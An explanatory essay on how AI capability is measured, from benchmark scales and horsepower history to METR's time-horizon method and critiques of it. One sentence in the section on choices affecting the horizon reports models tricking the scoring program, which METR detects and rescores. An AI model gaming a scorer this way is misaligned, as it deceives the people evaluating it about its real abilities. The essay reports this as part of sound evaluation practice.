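# Units for measuring AI capability

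## What a unit of capability has to do, and how to test one

A unit of capability is a fixed amount used to express and compare the abilities of different AI systems. People describe a model by the length of task it can finish, by rating points like a chess player's, by the training computation an older method would have needed to match it, by the percentage of people it outperforms, or by the dollar value of its work. Nobody has agreed on a standard unit, so the choice of unit strongly affects how large an advance looks.

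Take one upgrade. In early 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. A common yardstick for such a change is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. (METR is a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.) Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for the older model and about twelve for the newer. Those two numbers support several descriptions:

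- The horizon grew by seven hours. The whole earlier history of AI had brought it to five.
- The horizon grew 2.4 times, or by about 1.3 doublings.
- Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the upgrade brought roughly eight months of progress at the old pace.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that a doubling of the time horizon went with a gain of about 5 points. At that rate the upgrade was worth some 6 points, on a scale where GPT-5 stands at 150, which looks like a rise of 4%.

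The arithmetic is correct in all four descriptions. The measurement behind them is imprecise, because Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model, so the true multiple could be anywhere from barely above 1 to 13. But the four descriptions would differ just as much if the measurement were perfect.

### Why a percentage is not a unit

The most familiar measure of AI capability is the benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. It fails as a unit mainly because it has a floor and a ceiling. Two models that score zero may differ a great deal in ability, and so may two that score 99%. Epoch AI notes the same problem in its own data, where a wide range of index values corresponds to almost the same score near 0% and near 100%.

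The ceiling is already a practical problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning first. The model scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the usual curve no longer suited the data. To get even a rough estimate, the paper adds ten invented benchmarks, with tasks that take 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that the model would score zero on all of them.

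Percentage points between a test's floor and ceiling are not all worth the same. In a 2026 review of capability metrics, METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One remedy it describes is to count "nines", so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. By this measure, going from 40% to 45% adds 0.04 of a nine, while going from 95% to 99% adds 0.7.

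A percentage also depends on how much someone spends on repeated tries. METR cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% with one try to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. Percentages from different tests also cannot be converted into each other. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that the question set Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than an earlier one, MMLU, but that there is no obvious way to say how much harder.

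### Order, equal steps and a true zero

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what we can conclude from their numbers. All his types matter here except nominal scales, whose numbers only label things, like those on football shirts.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race show who was faster but not by how much, so an ordinal scale of capability could show only that one system is better than another. An interval scale also has equal steps. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and an interval scale of capability could similarly show that one upgrade brought twice the gain of another, or that progress is speeding up. It could not show that one system is twice as capable as another, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. "Twice as capable" is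 meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as mass and duration do.

This makes the 4% in the example meaningless. Epoch AI sets its scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Had it chosen 30 and 50, the same 6 points would have looked like a rise of 12%. Time has a true zero, so "2.4 times the horizon" is a valid statement about horizons, but that doesn't settle whether it is also a statement about capability.

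The claim that AI progress is exponential also requires equal steps, and people get this wrong more often. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, the ranking wouldn't determine what numbers to give them. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, which are fitted to wins and losses. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In a more extreme example from the paper, the average time a system runs between failures can go to infinity as the percentage of answers it gets right reaches 100.

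### What "natural" can mean here

Picking a natural unit would be an appealing way to settle such disputes. In physics, a natural unit is strictly one whose size comes from a constant of nature, such as the speed of light or the charge of the electron, so physicists who had never met would arrive at the same one. Everyday units began with more ordinary reference points. The metre was at first one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and early thermometer scales used the freezing and boiling points of water. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes following these everyday units for AI by choosing reference points that people know, then working out whether differences or ratios on the resulting scale mean anything.

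No known constant of nature defines a unit of capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast the time horizon with the number of transistors on a chip or the carbon dioxide in the air, which people measure directly. A horizon is a statistical estimate, and a better statistical model can change it. A candidate unit can therefore be natural only in the weaker sense that something other than the test-maker's taste fixes its size and that the regularities of AI progress look simple when expressed in it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes the bit, the unit of information, as such a unit because bits add up and have an absolute zero. These properties give information a sound scale, but they don't by themselves show that capability grows in proportion to bits. Ord is unsure whether there is a fact of the matter about which measure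 is more natural.

### The logistic success model

Several of the units in use rest on one assumption about how success depends on ability, so it pays to have the formula at hand. Let *p* be the chance that a solver completes a task. The odds of success are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The logistic success model assumes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{slope} \times (\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}).$$

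With a slope of 1, the solver's lead over the task translates into chances like this:

| Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Each step down the table multiplies the odds by 2.7, but the increase in percentage points shrinks from 23 to 3. This is the unequal-points problem again. One proposed solution is to measure in log-odds, which makes every step the same size.

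In practice, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand. Statisticians estimate both by finding the values that best reproduce a large record of who succeeded at what, a technique that educational testers call item response theory. An Elo rating comes from nearly the same formula, with an opponent in place of the task. ECI uses whole benchmarks in place of tasks. For the time horizon, METR uses the logarithm of human time (how long a qualified person takes) as the difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian regard tying ability to an outside scale in this way as the key idea of the method. The Lexile scale had earlier done something similar for reading tests.

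The slope, which is how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder, may not be the same everywhere. A solver one step ahead of the task succeeds 62% of the time if the slope is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks do differ in slope as well as in difficulty. Where they do, a fixed gain in ability doesn't produce a fixed gain in log-odds, so "one step" can't be defined simply as a fixed gain in log-odds.

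The equal steps of a fitted ability scale are chosen for convenience, a deeper problem that psychometricians have argued over for decades. Suppose one analyst reports abilities of 1, 2 and 3, and a colleague reports the exponentials of those numbers, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, and rewrites the formula to match. Their predictions agree for every solver and every task. As *Artificiality's First Exam* notes, any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally valid model. It also cites a defence, that "student 1 has twice the odds of student 2 on this class of questions" is a perfectly meaningful statement. That statement is meaningful, but it is about odds on those questions. Treating it as a statement about ability requires a further decision that can't be made from the data.

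### From the score to what one cares about

Any claim about the size of an advance relies on two inferences, first from the measurement to the thing it measures, and then from that thing to whatever the speaker cares about. Suppose one typist copies a page in ten minutes and another takes twenty. Luck with the page aside, the first types twice as fast, so the first inference preserves the ratio. But nobody would conclude that the faster typist is twice as good a secretary, though most people would bet on them being somewhat better.

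Claims about order can hold even when the links are loose, provided each link runs in the right direction more often than not. Claims about amounts need nearly lawlike links with a known shape, and AI measurement has few of those. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) shows how loose the link between ability and benchmark results can be, citing audits in which faulty questions or irrelevant changes of phrasing altered the results while the ability being tested stayed the same. The link between index scores and real work can also be loose. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The index may still rank models correctly, but a top rank doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a given job.

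### One number for many abilities

A more basic objection is that there is no single thing to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists the cognitive abilities that a generally intelligent system would have to match, and proposes evaluating systems on all of them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* proposes a portfolio of measures, each with a stated role, and argues against averaging them into one "AGI score". Ord mentions the AI researcher François Chollet's more radical view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. If Chollet is right, even a complete list of a system's skills leaves out how much data and computation it needed to acquire them.

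Scores on different tests mostly rise together. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming too, so a single index can summarize dozens of benchmarks reasonably well. METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons outside software, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling links two measures that are built quite differently.

The reply seems right, but it supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it. A child's height and vocabulary also rise together for many years, but they still need separate units. Skills that improve together justify a rough common ranking, but they don't determine how much improvement in mathematics equals a given gain in programming. The correlation could also weaken if developers trained for some skills at the expense of others. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index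 value while being very capable in its own field.

### Five tests for a candidate

The ideal unit would be invariant, meaning that it would stand for the same amount of capability along the whole range, across task domains and across model generations. The first three tests below check for invariance, and the other two check whether the unit is usable.

1. *Equal steps along the range.* A gain of one unit should mean as much among weak systems as among strong ones. Nguyen and Fithian checked this for the time horizon on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty; they let the data choose the curve. It came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten.

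2. *The same meaning across domains.* If a unit passes, a buyer can predict how a system will do on a new kind of task without trying it, which METR gives as a main attraction of measures based on human effort. The prospects are not good for the time horizon: METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

3. *The same meaning across model generations.* Epoch AI refits its index as models and benchmarks arrive, so a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Measures based on human effort have a different weakness. METR notes that some of them become undefined or uninformative once a system outperforms people at every level of spending.

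4. *A reference that others can reproduce.* The reference is whatever fixes the size of the unit, such as a group of timed engineers or a pool of opponents. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in all variations. A reference may thus be too shaky for "this model has a five-hour horizon" and still good enough for "horizons double twice a year". One possible bias remained out of reach: if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, that could change the doubling time too.

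5. *A link to something people care about.* Hours and dollars start with an advantage, since employers already budget in both. Epoch AI ties its index to no outside quantity, which lets it combine many benchmarks but, as Nguyen and Fithian remark, makes the result harder to interpret. An index point acquires a practical meaning only once someone has related it to output, prices or harm.

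## Horsepower: measuring a machine by the labor it replaces

Builders of steam engines first used horsepower to tell buyers how many horses an engine could replace. Engineers later applied the unit to ships, cars and electric motors without comparing them to horses. Several proposed units of AI capability also start from a comparison with a worker, so it matters how horsepower kept its meaning after engineers dropped the comparison.

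Thomas Savery, who invented the first widely used steam engine, compared its work to that of horses in his prospectus of 1702. He wanted to sell the engine mainly for pumping water out of mines, where owners used horses. He argued that an engine that raised as much water as two horses working together did the labor of ten or twelve, because an owner had to keep that many to have two at work all the time. *Age of Invention: Sweet on Savery* takes this to mean that he counted ten horsepower rather than two. Modern horsepower measures the engine's rate of work, which gives two, though a mine owner would have cared more about how many horses he no longer had to keep.

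### Watt's horse

James Watt needed to compare his engines with horses to set a price. From the 1770s he charged a royalty of one third of the coal that his engine saved over an older Newcomen engine. The Engines of Our Ingenuity recounts that this didn't work for customers who had only horses. For them he had to work out how many horses an engine was worth.

He took a horse that turned a mill by walking in a circle 12 feet from the center. It went round 144 times an hour, or 2.4 times a minute, and he judged that it pulled with a force of 180 pounds. Multiplying distance by force gives its work in foot-pounds, where one foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot:

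$$2.4 \times 2\pi \times 12 \times 180 \approx 32{,}600 \text{ foot-pounds per minute}$$

In 1783 Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton settled on 33,000, which is about 746 watts.

Histories agree more on that result than on how Watt reached it. H. W. Dickinson's biography of Watt, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Horsepower*, gives the same circle and pull but a total of 32,400, and Dickinson admits that nobody knows where Watt got the 180 pounds. Watt may have assumed two and a half turns a minute and taken the circumference as three times the diameter, which gives exactly 32,400, but this is a guess. In Dickinson's account, Watt relied on data that someone gave him, while in others he tested strong London brewery horses in 1782. Commercial Motor's *Mechanical Horse-Power*, from 1906, describes an average horse lifting 150 pounds, which gives 33,000 at a walk of two and a half miles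 an hour.

Most other estimates of a horse's power were lower than Watt's. John Smeaton, an engineer who compared engines with horses before Watt did, arrived at 22,916 foot-pounds per minute. John Desaguliers, who wrote on the subject in the 1720s, is usually credited with a figure of 44,000, although one nineteenth-century treatise credits him with 27,500, which other histories attribute to Thomas Tredgold. *Animal Power*, a table of working rules, gives a mill horse's pull as only 100 pounds at two miles an hour over an eight-hour day. A modern table by Thayer Watkins gives a draft horse's pull as 120 pounds at 3.6 feet per second.

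| Source of the estimate | Foot-pounds per minute | In Watt's horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Desaguliers | 44,000 | 1.33 |
| Boulton and Watt | 33,000 | 1.00 |
| Tredgold | 27,500 | 0.83 |
| Watkins | 25,920 | 0.79 |
| Smeaton | 22,916 | 0.69 |
| *Animal Power*, mill horse | 17,600 | 0.53 |

(Watkins prints 0.864 horsepower for the draft horse, apparently because the table divides by 500 foot-pounds per second rather than 550.)

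The highest figure is two and a half times the lowest, partly because the horses differed and partly because the jobs did. *Animal Power* rates a horse on a good road at 150 pounds of pull at two and a half miles an hour, which is exactly one horsepower, but gives it only about half that power in a mill. Watt based his calculation on a mill horse, so by this standard he overrated its power by nearly a factor of two. A buyer who replaced ten ordinary mill horses with a ten-horsepower engine therefore had no reason to complain, since the engine could do more work than the horses. It is unclear whether Watt overrated the horse on purpose.

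### How the horse dropped out

This uncertainty did not damage the unit. Once engine builders had agreed on 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, anyone could check an engine's power with a weight, a rope and a clock, and later with a brake on the turning shaft. Commercial Motor noted in 1906 that mechanical horsepower has one definite value, while the power of a real horse varies. By the middle of the nineteenth century, few people were buying engines to replace horses, and no contract depended on the comparison. If Boulton and Watt had adopted Smeaton's estimate of a horse's power, every engine today would be rated at 44% more horsepower, but the ratio between any two engines would be the same.

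An engine's power could be measured in horses because both deliver mechanical work. A foot-pound of work raises the same amount of water whether it comes from muscle or steam. It is also the same amount of work in a mine, a mill or a ship, so horsepower keeps its meaning across domains, at least for jobs where mechanical work is what the buyer needs. Horsepower has a true zero, and the figures for separate engines can be added to give a total for a whole country. Tredgold, in a preface quoted in the Devon and Exeter Institution's *Tredgold’s The steam engine (1838)*, repeated an estimate that Great Britain's steam power in 1825 equaled 320,000 horses "in constant action".

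The last three words raise the issue of shifts, as Savery's ten horses did. Tredgold's treatise, *The steam engine*, defines a horse's day's work as one horsepower for eight hours. If "constant" meant day and night, matching Britain's engines would have taken at least 960,000 horses.

The unit also does not measure short bursts. In a 1993 letter to *Nature*, the biologists R. D. Stevenson and R. J. Wassersug compared the power a horse can sustain with the power it can produce briefly. Data from the 1925 Iowa State Fair, along with older farming advice, supported about one horsepower over a working day, so Watt's figure was close for a good draft horse. The peak measured over a few seconds at the fair was 14.9 horsepower. According to BBC Science Focus' *How much horsepower does a horse have?*, Stevenson and Wassersug also calculated a theoretical limit of 18,000 watts, or about 24 horsepower,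 by assuming that muscle produces 100 watts per kilogram, the low end of the known range.

A one-horsepower motor can replace a horse at a steady pump but be useless for dragging a cart out of a ditch. Rating any worker by a single number has this problem, because the rate of work depends on how long the worker has to keep it up. The spread is similar for people, who can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower all day and produce a little over one horsepower for a moment.

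### One name, several quantities

The meaning of "horsepower" changed even after the unit had a physical definition. The mildest example is metric horsepower, the power needed to raise 75 kilograms by one metre in one second. It is 1.4% smaller than Watt's horsepower, and a conversion factor corrects for the difference.

Boiler horsepower is a rate of heating, equal to about 9,810 watts, or 13 times a mechanical horsepower. Engineers at the Philadelphia Centennial Exhibition of 1876 found that the best steam engines there used about 30 pounds of steam an hour for each horsepower they produced, so they called a boiler that could supply this much a one-horsepower boiler. The name made sense while engines needed that much steam, but with a more efficient engine, a 100-horsepower boiler can drive well over 100 horsepower of machinery.

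Nominal horsepower failed in a similar way. Early in the nineteenth century, builders estimated an engine's power from the area and speed of its piston, assuming that the steam pushed with 7 pounds per square inch. Then steam pressures rose. The Royal Navy's HMS Dee had a nominal 200 horsepower but produced 272, as measured from the pressure in its cylinders. HMS Penelope had a nominal 600 and produced 4,703. The error had grown from a factor of 1.4 to nearly 8, so buyers could not rely on nominal figures to compare ships of different generations.

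Tax authorities did more damage, since carmakers could respond to the formula. The rating that Britain's Royal Automobile Club devised around 1910 used only the width of the cylinders (the bore, *D*, in inches) and their number, *n*:

$$\text{taxable horsepower} = \frac{D^2 n}{2.5}$$

The taxable figure was reasonably close to real power at first. But the formula leaves out the stroke, the distance the piston travels, so for decades British carmakers made engines larger without raising the tax by giving them long, narrow cylinders. Long strokes limit how fast an engine can turn, which limits its power and efficiency. Jaguar's 3.4-litre engine of the 1950s still had a bore of 83 millimetres and a stroke of 106, giving it 25.6 taxable horsepower. An engine of the same volume with equal bore and stroke would have been rated at about 30. In some cars, real output eventually reached ten or more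 times the taxable figure.

Even when engines were measured directly, their horsepower ratings depended on the test conditions, though the definition of the unit stayed the same. Before the 1972 model year, American carmakers advertised "gross" horsepower, measured on a test engine without its alternator, fan or water pump. In 2005 the Society of Automotive Engineers tightened its rules again because results still depended on factors such as the amount of oil in the crankcase and the octane of the fuel. According to *Horsepower*, Toyota had rated one 3.3-litre engine at 225 horsepower, but under the new rules it was rated at 218 in a Lexus and 210 in a Camry.

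### Candles, laborers and human computers

Candlepower followed much the same path as horsepower. A British law of 1860 defined it as the light of a spermaceti candle burning 120 grains of wax an hour, and inspectors used it to check the quality of gas lighting. They compared two lights by moving one until both lit a surface equally, then calculated the ratio from the distances. Candles flicker and vary, so laboratories replaced them with standard lamps and then, in 1948, with glowing platinum. Since 1979 the candela, a unit of almost the same size, has been defined by a stated power of green light. The definition still depends on the human eye, because standards bodies chose the color and power to suit the vision of people who want light to see by. Candlepower can also mislead, because it measures brightness in only one direction. A small lamp with a good reflector can have thousands of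 candlepower and still give off little light overall.

The man-day never made the same transition. Late in the eighteenth century, the French physicist Charles-Augustin Coulomb tried to measure how much work a man can do in a day. He calculated that a man climbing with no load could, by raising his own weight, do work equal to lifting 205 kilograms by one kilometre. Spread over eight hours, that is about 70 watts, a little under a tenth of a horsepower. Men who carried 68-kilogram loads of firewood upstairs did work equal to lifting only 109 kilograms by one kilometre, of which the firewood accounted for 54 and their own bodies for the rest.

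Both are full days of hard work, but the employer gets almost four times as much from one as from the other. This gap interested Coulomb because he wanted to know which arrangement of the work yields the most for a given amount of fatigue. A man-day has no fixed number of foot-pounds, and Eugene Ferguson's *The Measurement of the "Man-Day"* (1971) traces the long effort to find one. Project managers still use the man-day, but as a measure of the time they have to pay for, however much work gets done in it.

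Mental work has had at least one such unit. David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* (2005), a history of people who did scientific calculations by hand, mentions the "kilogirl" from the American war effort of the 1940s. It apparently meant a thousand hours of computing labor, mostly done by women. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the path of one artillery shell, and the early electronic computer ENIAC needed about 30 seconds. ENIAC therefore did the work of about 2,400 people, or 2.4 kilogirls an hour. Nobody kept the unit, since operations per second measure the same thing and anyone can count them without timing a person.

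A unit based on a worker's labor can become independent of the worker only if the worker and the machine produce the same thing, that thing can be measured with no worker present, and it is most of what the buyer wants. Pumping and routine arithmetic met these conditions, but a day's labor in general did not. Units that express AI capability in human time or human-equivalent hours look closer to the man-day so far, because no instrument can measure how much thinking an hour of an engineer's work contains. A fixed set of tasks with recorded human times can serve as a standard for a while, as the spermaceti candle did for light. But physicists could replace the candle only because they had a quantity to put in its place, and nobody has found one for general intellectual work.

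Even a successful unit measures only part of the job. A horse on a farm also steers around obstacles, finds its own way home and produces more horses, none of which counts toward its horsepower. The omission was larger with human computers, because someone also had to break a problem into steps, choose a method and notice when a result looked wrong. By the count in kilogirls, ENIAC made 2,400 human computers unnecessary, but the US Army still needed people to set up problems on it and picked six women from among its human computers.

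## Human task time: how a time horizon is measured

The time horizon uses the hours an engineer works on a task as a measure of its difficulty, without trying to measure the work itself. The idea predates the measurement. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a continuous scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, and discussions often treat it as a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as answering trivia questions, recognizing objects in pictures, and telling whether a sentence is grammatical.

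Nobody can test a model on "most cognitive tasks", so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used only software and research engineering tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tested whether a model finishes a task, whereas Ngo had asked whether it does better than an expert given the same amount of time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. When METR published the first version of the paper in March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. A later version adds OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days).

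The researchers also read samples of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

### From a set of tasks to a number

METR starts by choosing tasks. Each comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it. The 2025 paper used 170 of them: 66 single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, 97 tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. Here are five examples:

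| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

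The 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the change, notes that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours rather than two and a half. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people attempt a typical task. METR could not get a valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. The 2025 paper relied on estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%.

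METR then gives each model the same tasks and a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. It runs each model six times on every task. For tasks that have a graded score rather than a right answer, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For the eight-hour research problems in the 2025 paper, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

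The last step is to fit a curve. With human time as the difficulty, the logistic success model takes this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. METR fits *h* and *β* to the model's successes and failures. It gives each task less weight the larger its family of similar tasks, so that large families don't dominate the fit. For example, nine tasks from one family count as much as three unrelated tasks.

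METR's original method gives every model its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a variant, first tried for METR, in which all models share one slope. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared-slope version better predicted results that were left out of the fit. Neither version uses release dates in the fit. METR plots the fitted horizons against release dates afterwards, so its finding of steady exponential growth was not built into the method.

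### A worked example

Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so its log-odds are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is a 77% chance of success. The other lengths work the same way:

| Human time | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
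| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

Running the calculation backwards gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and a task 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours takes about 24 minutes. The same model's 90% horizon is under 10 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 36 seconds.

These numbers are close to METR's results for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) gives in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those results imply a slope a little under 0.6.

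A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks could mean that the model always solves half of them, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for users than a 50% chance on every task, provided they can find out which tasks belong to which group, but the time horizon alone doesn't show this.

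### Choices that move the number

The success level affects the measured time horizon most. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the same model can have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The doubling times at the two levels were almost identical, at 204 and 207 days.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at hard tasks. Suppose a successor to the model in the example still succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks but succeeds on 40% of 8-hour tasks rather than 23%. The curve through those two points is flatter, with a slope of 0.4. The 50% horizon doubles to four hours, but the 80% horizon drops from 24 minutes to 22, even though the model has not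 got worse at any task. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Many buyers would prefer a 99% horizon, but METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a single broken task could distort the result.

The choice of people to time can matter as much as the success level. METR's contractors are skilled but new to the code. Kwa and colleagues compared them with the people who maintained the code on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times and worse than one would expect from the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would therefore be about 7 to 24 minutes if based on maintainers' times.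 The maintainers' times are the relevant ones for a company that wants to know how much of its own staff's work a model could take over.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, making the recorded times too short wherever slow workers tend to fail. In the 2025 paper, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in only 286. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after eight, METR records two hours, although the fourth person would have needed more than eight. ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%, so a two-hour horizon becomes two and a half to three hours.

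The same reanalysis, from November 2026, treated the human times as uncertain, whereas METR's analysis takes them as exact. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%, since they were already wide. As noted earlier, doubling times held up much better than the horizons. This is because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same.

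Errors in the human task times distort the doubling time only when they depend on the length of the task. Say one model has a true horizon of 16 minutes and its successor has one of 64, which is two doublings. If the times for easy tasks are half what they should be and those for hard tasks are right, the models appear to be at 8 and 64 minutes, which is three doublings, and progress looks 50% faster. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes whose human times are estimates. The horizon doubled about every 70 days there, against 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers worked on the harder tasks. If they did, long tasks would instead look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than reported.

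Every run of a model also has a limit on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Too tight a limit would stop models partway through long tasks and lower the horizon for a reason unrelated to ability, so METR checks whether each model had enough time and tokens. It also uses automated searches, followed by several human reviewers, to find runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and rescores them. Another evaluator could set different limits, or judge differently which runs to rescore, and report a different horizon for the same model. The standard horizon does not account for the cost of a run.

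### Running out of long tasks

By 2026 the largest source of error was a lack of hard tasks. METR (2026) reports that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. Estimating the 50% point requires tasks that the model often fails, and the best models failed few. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May and warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

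With so few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. METR (2026) describes a mistake in its regularization, which pulls fitted values toward moderate ones so that a few data points cannot dominate. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The statistical uncertainty was larger. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

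Part of this uncertainty cancels out when one compares models. If the tasks in a suite happen to be easy for their length, all horizons rise together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single point on it. This doesn't help someone who has to make a decision about one particular model.

Timing people on long tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Having just two specialists do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The specialists also have to complete the tasks successfully, and many people fail at long ones.

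### The dispute over the graph

Nguyen and Fithian say METR's plot of horizons against release dates helped start the campaign to slow AI development. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that people conclude far too much from the plot, in particular that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Witkin's criticisms concern the people whose times METR uses and how realistic the tasks are.

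METR's own records partly support the complaint about the human sample. With about four attempts per task and many failures, one unusually fast or slow engineer can shift a task's human time substantially, and over a quarter of the times in the current suite did not come from timed attempts. METR replies that its contractors are qualified and that it wants people without special knowledge of the task, because the models have none either. It concedes that its times are probably longer than a professional would need in a familiar job. The reply is convincing for the trend, which a constant error would not change, but much less so for the horizon of a single model.

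METR also largely accepts the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they had improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. In later work, METR found that performance was substantially lower when people judged the output as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

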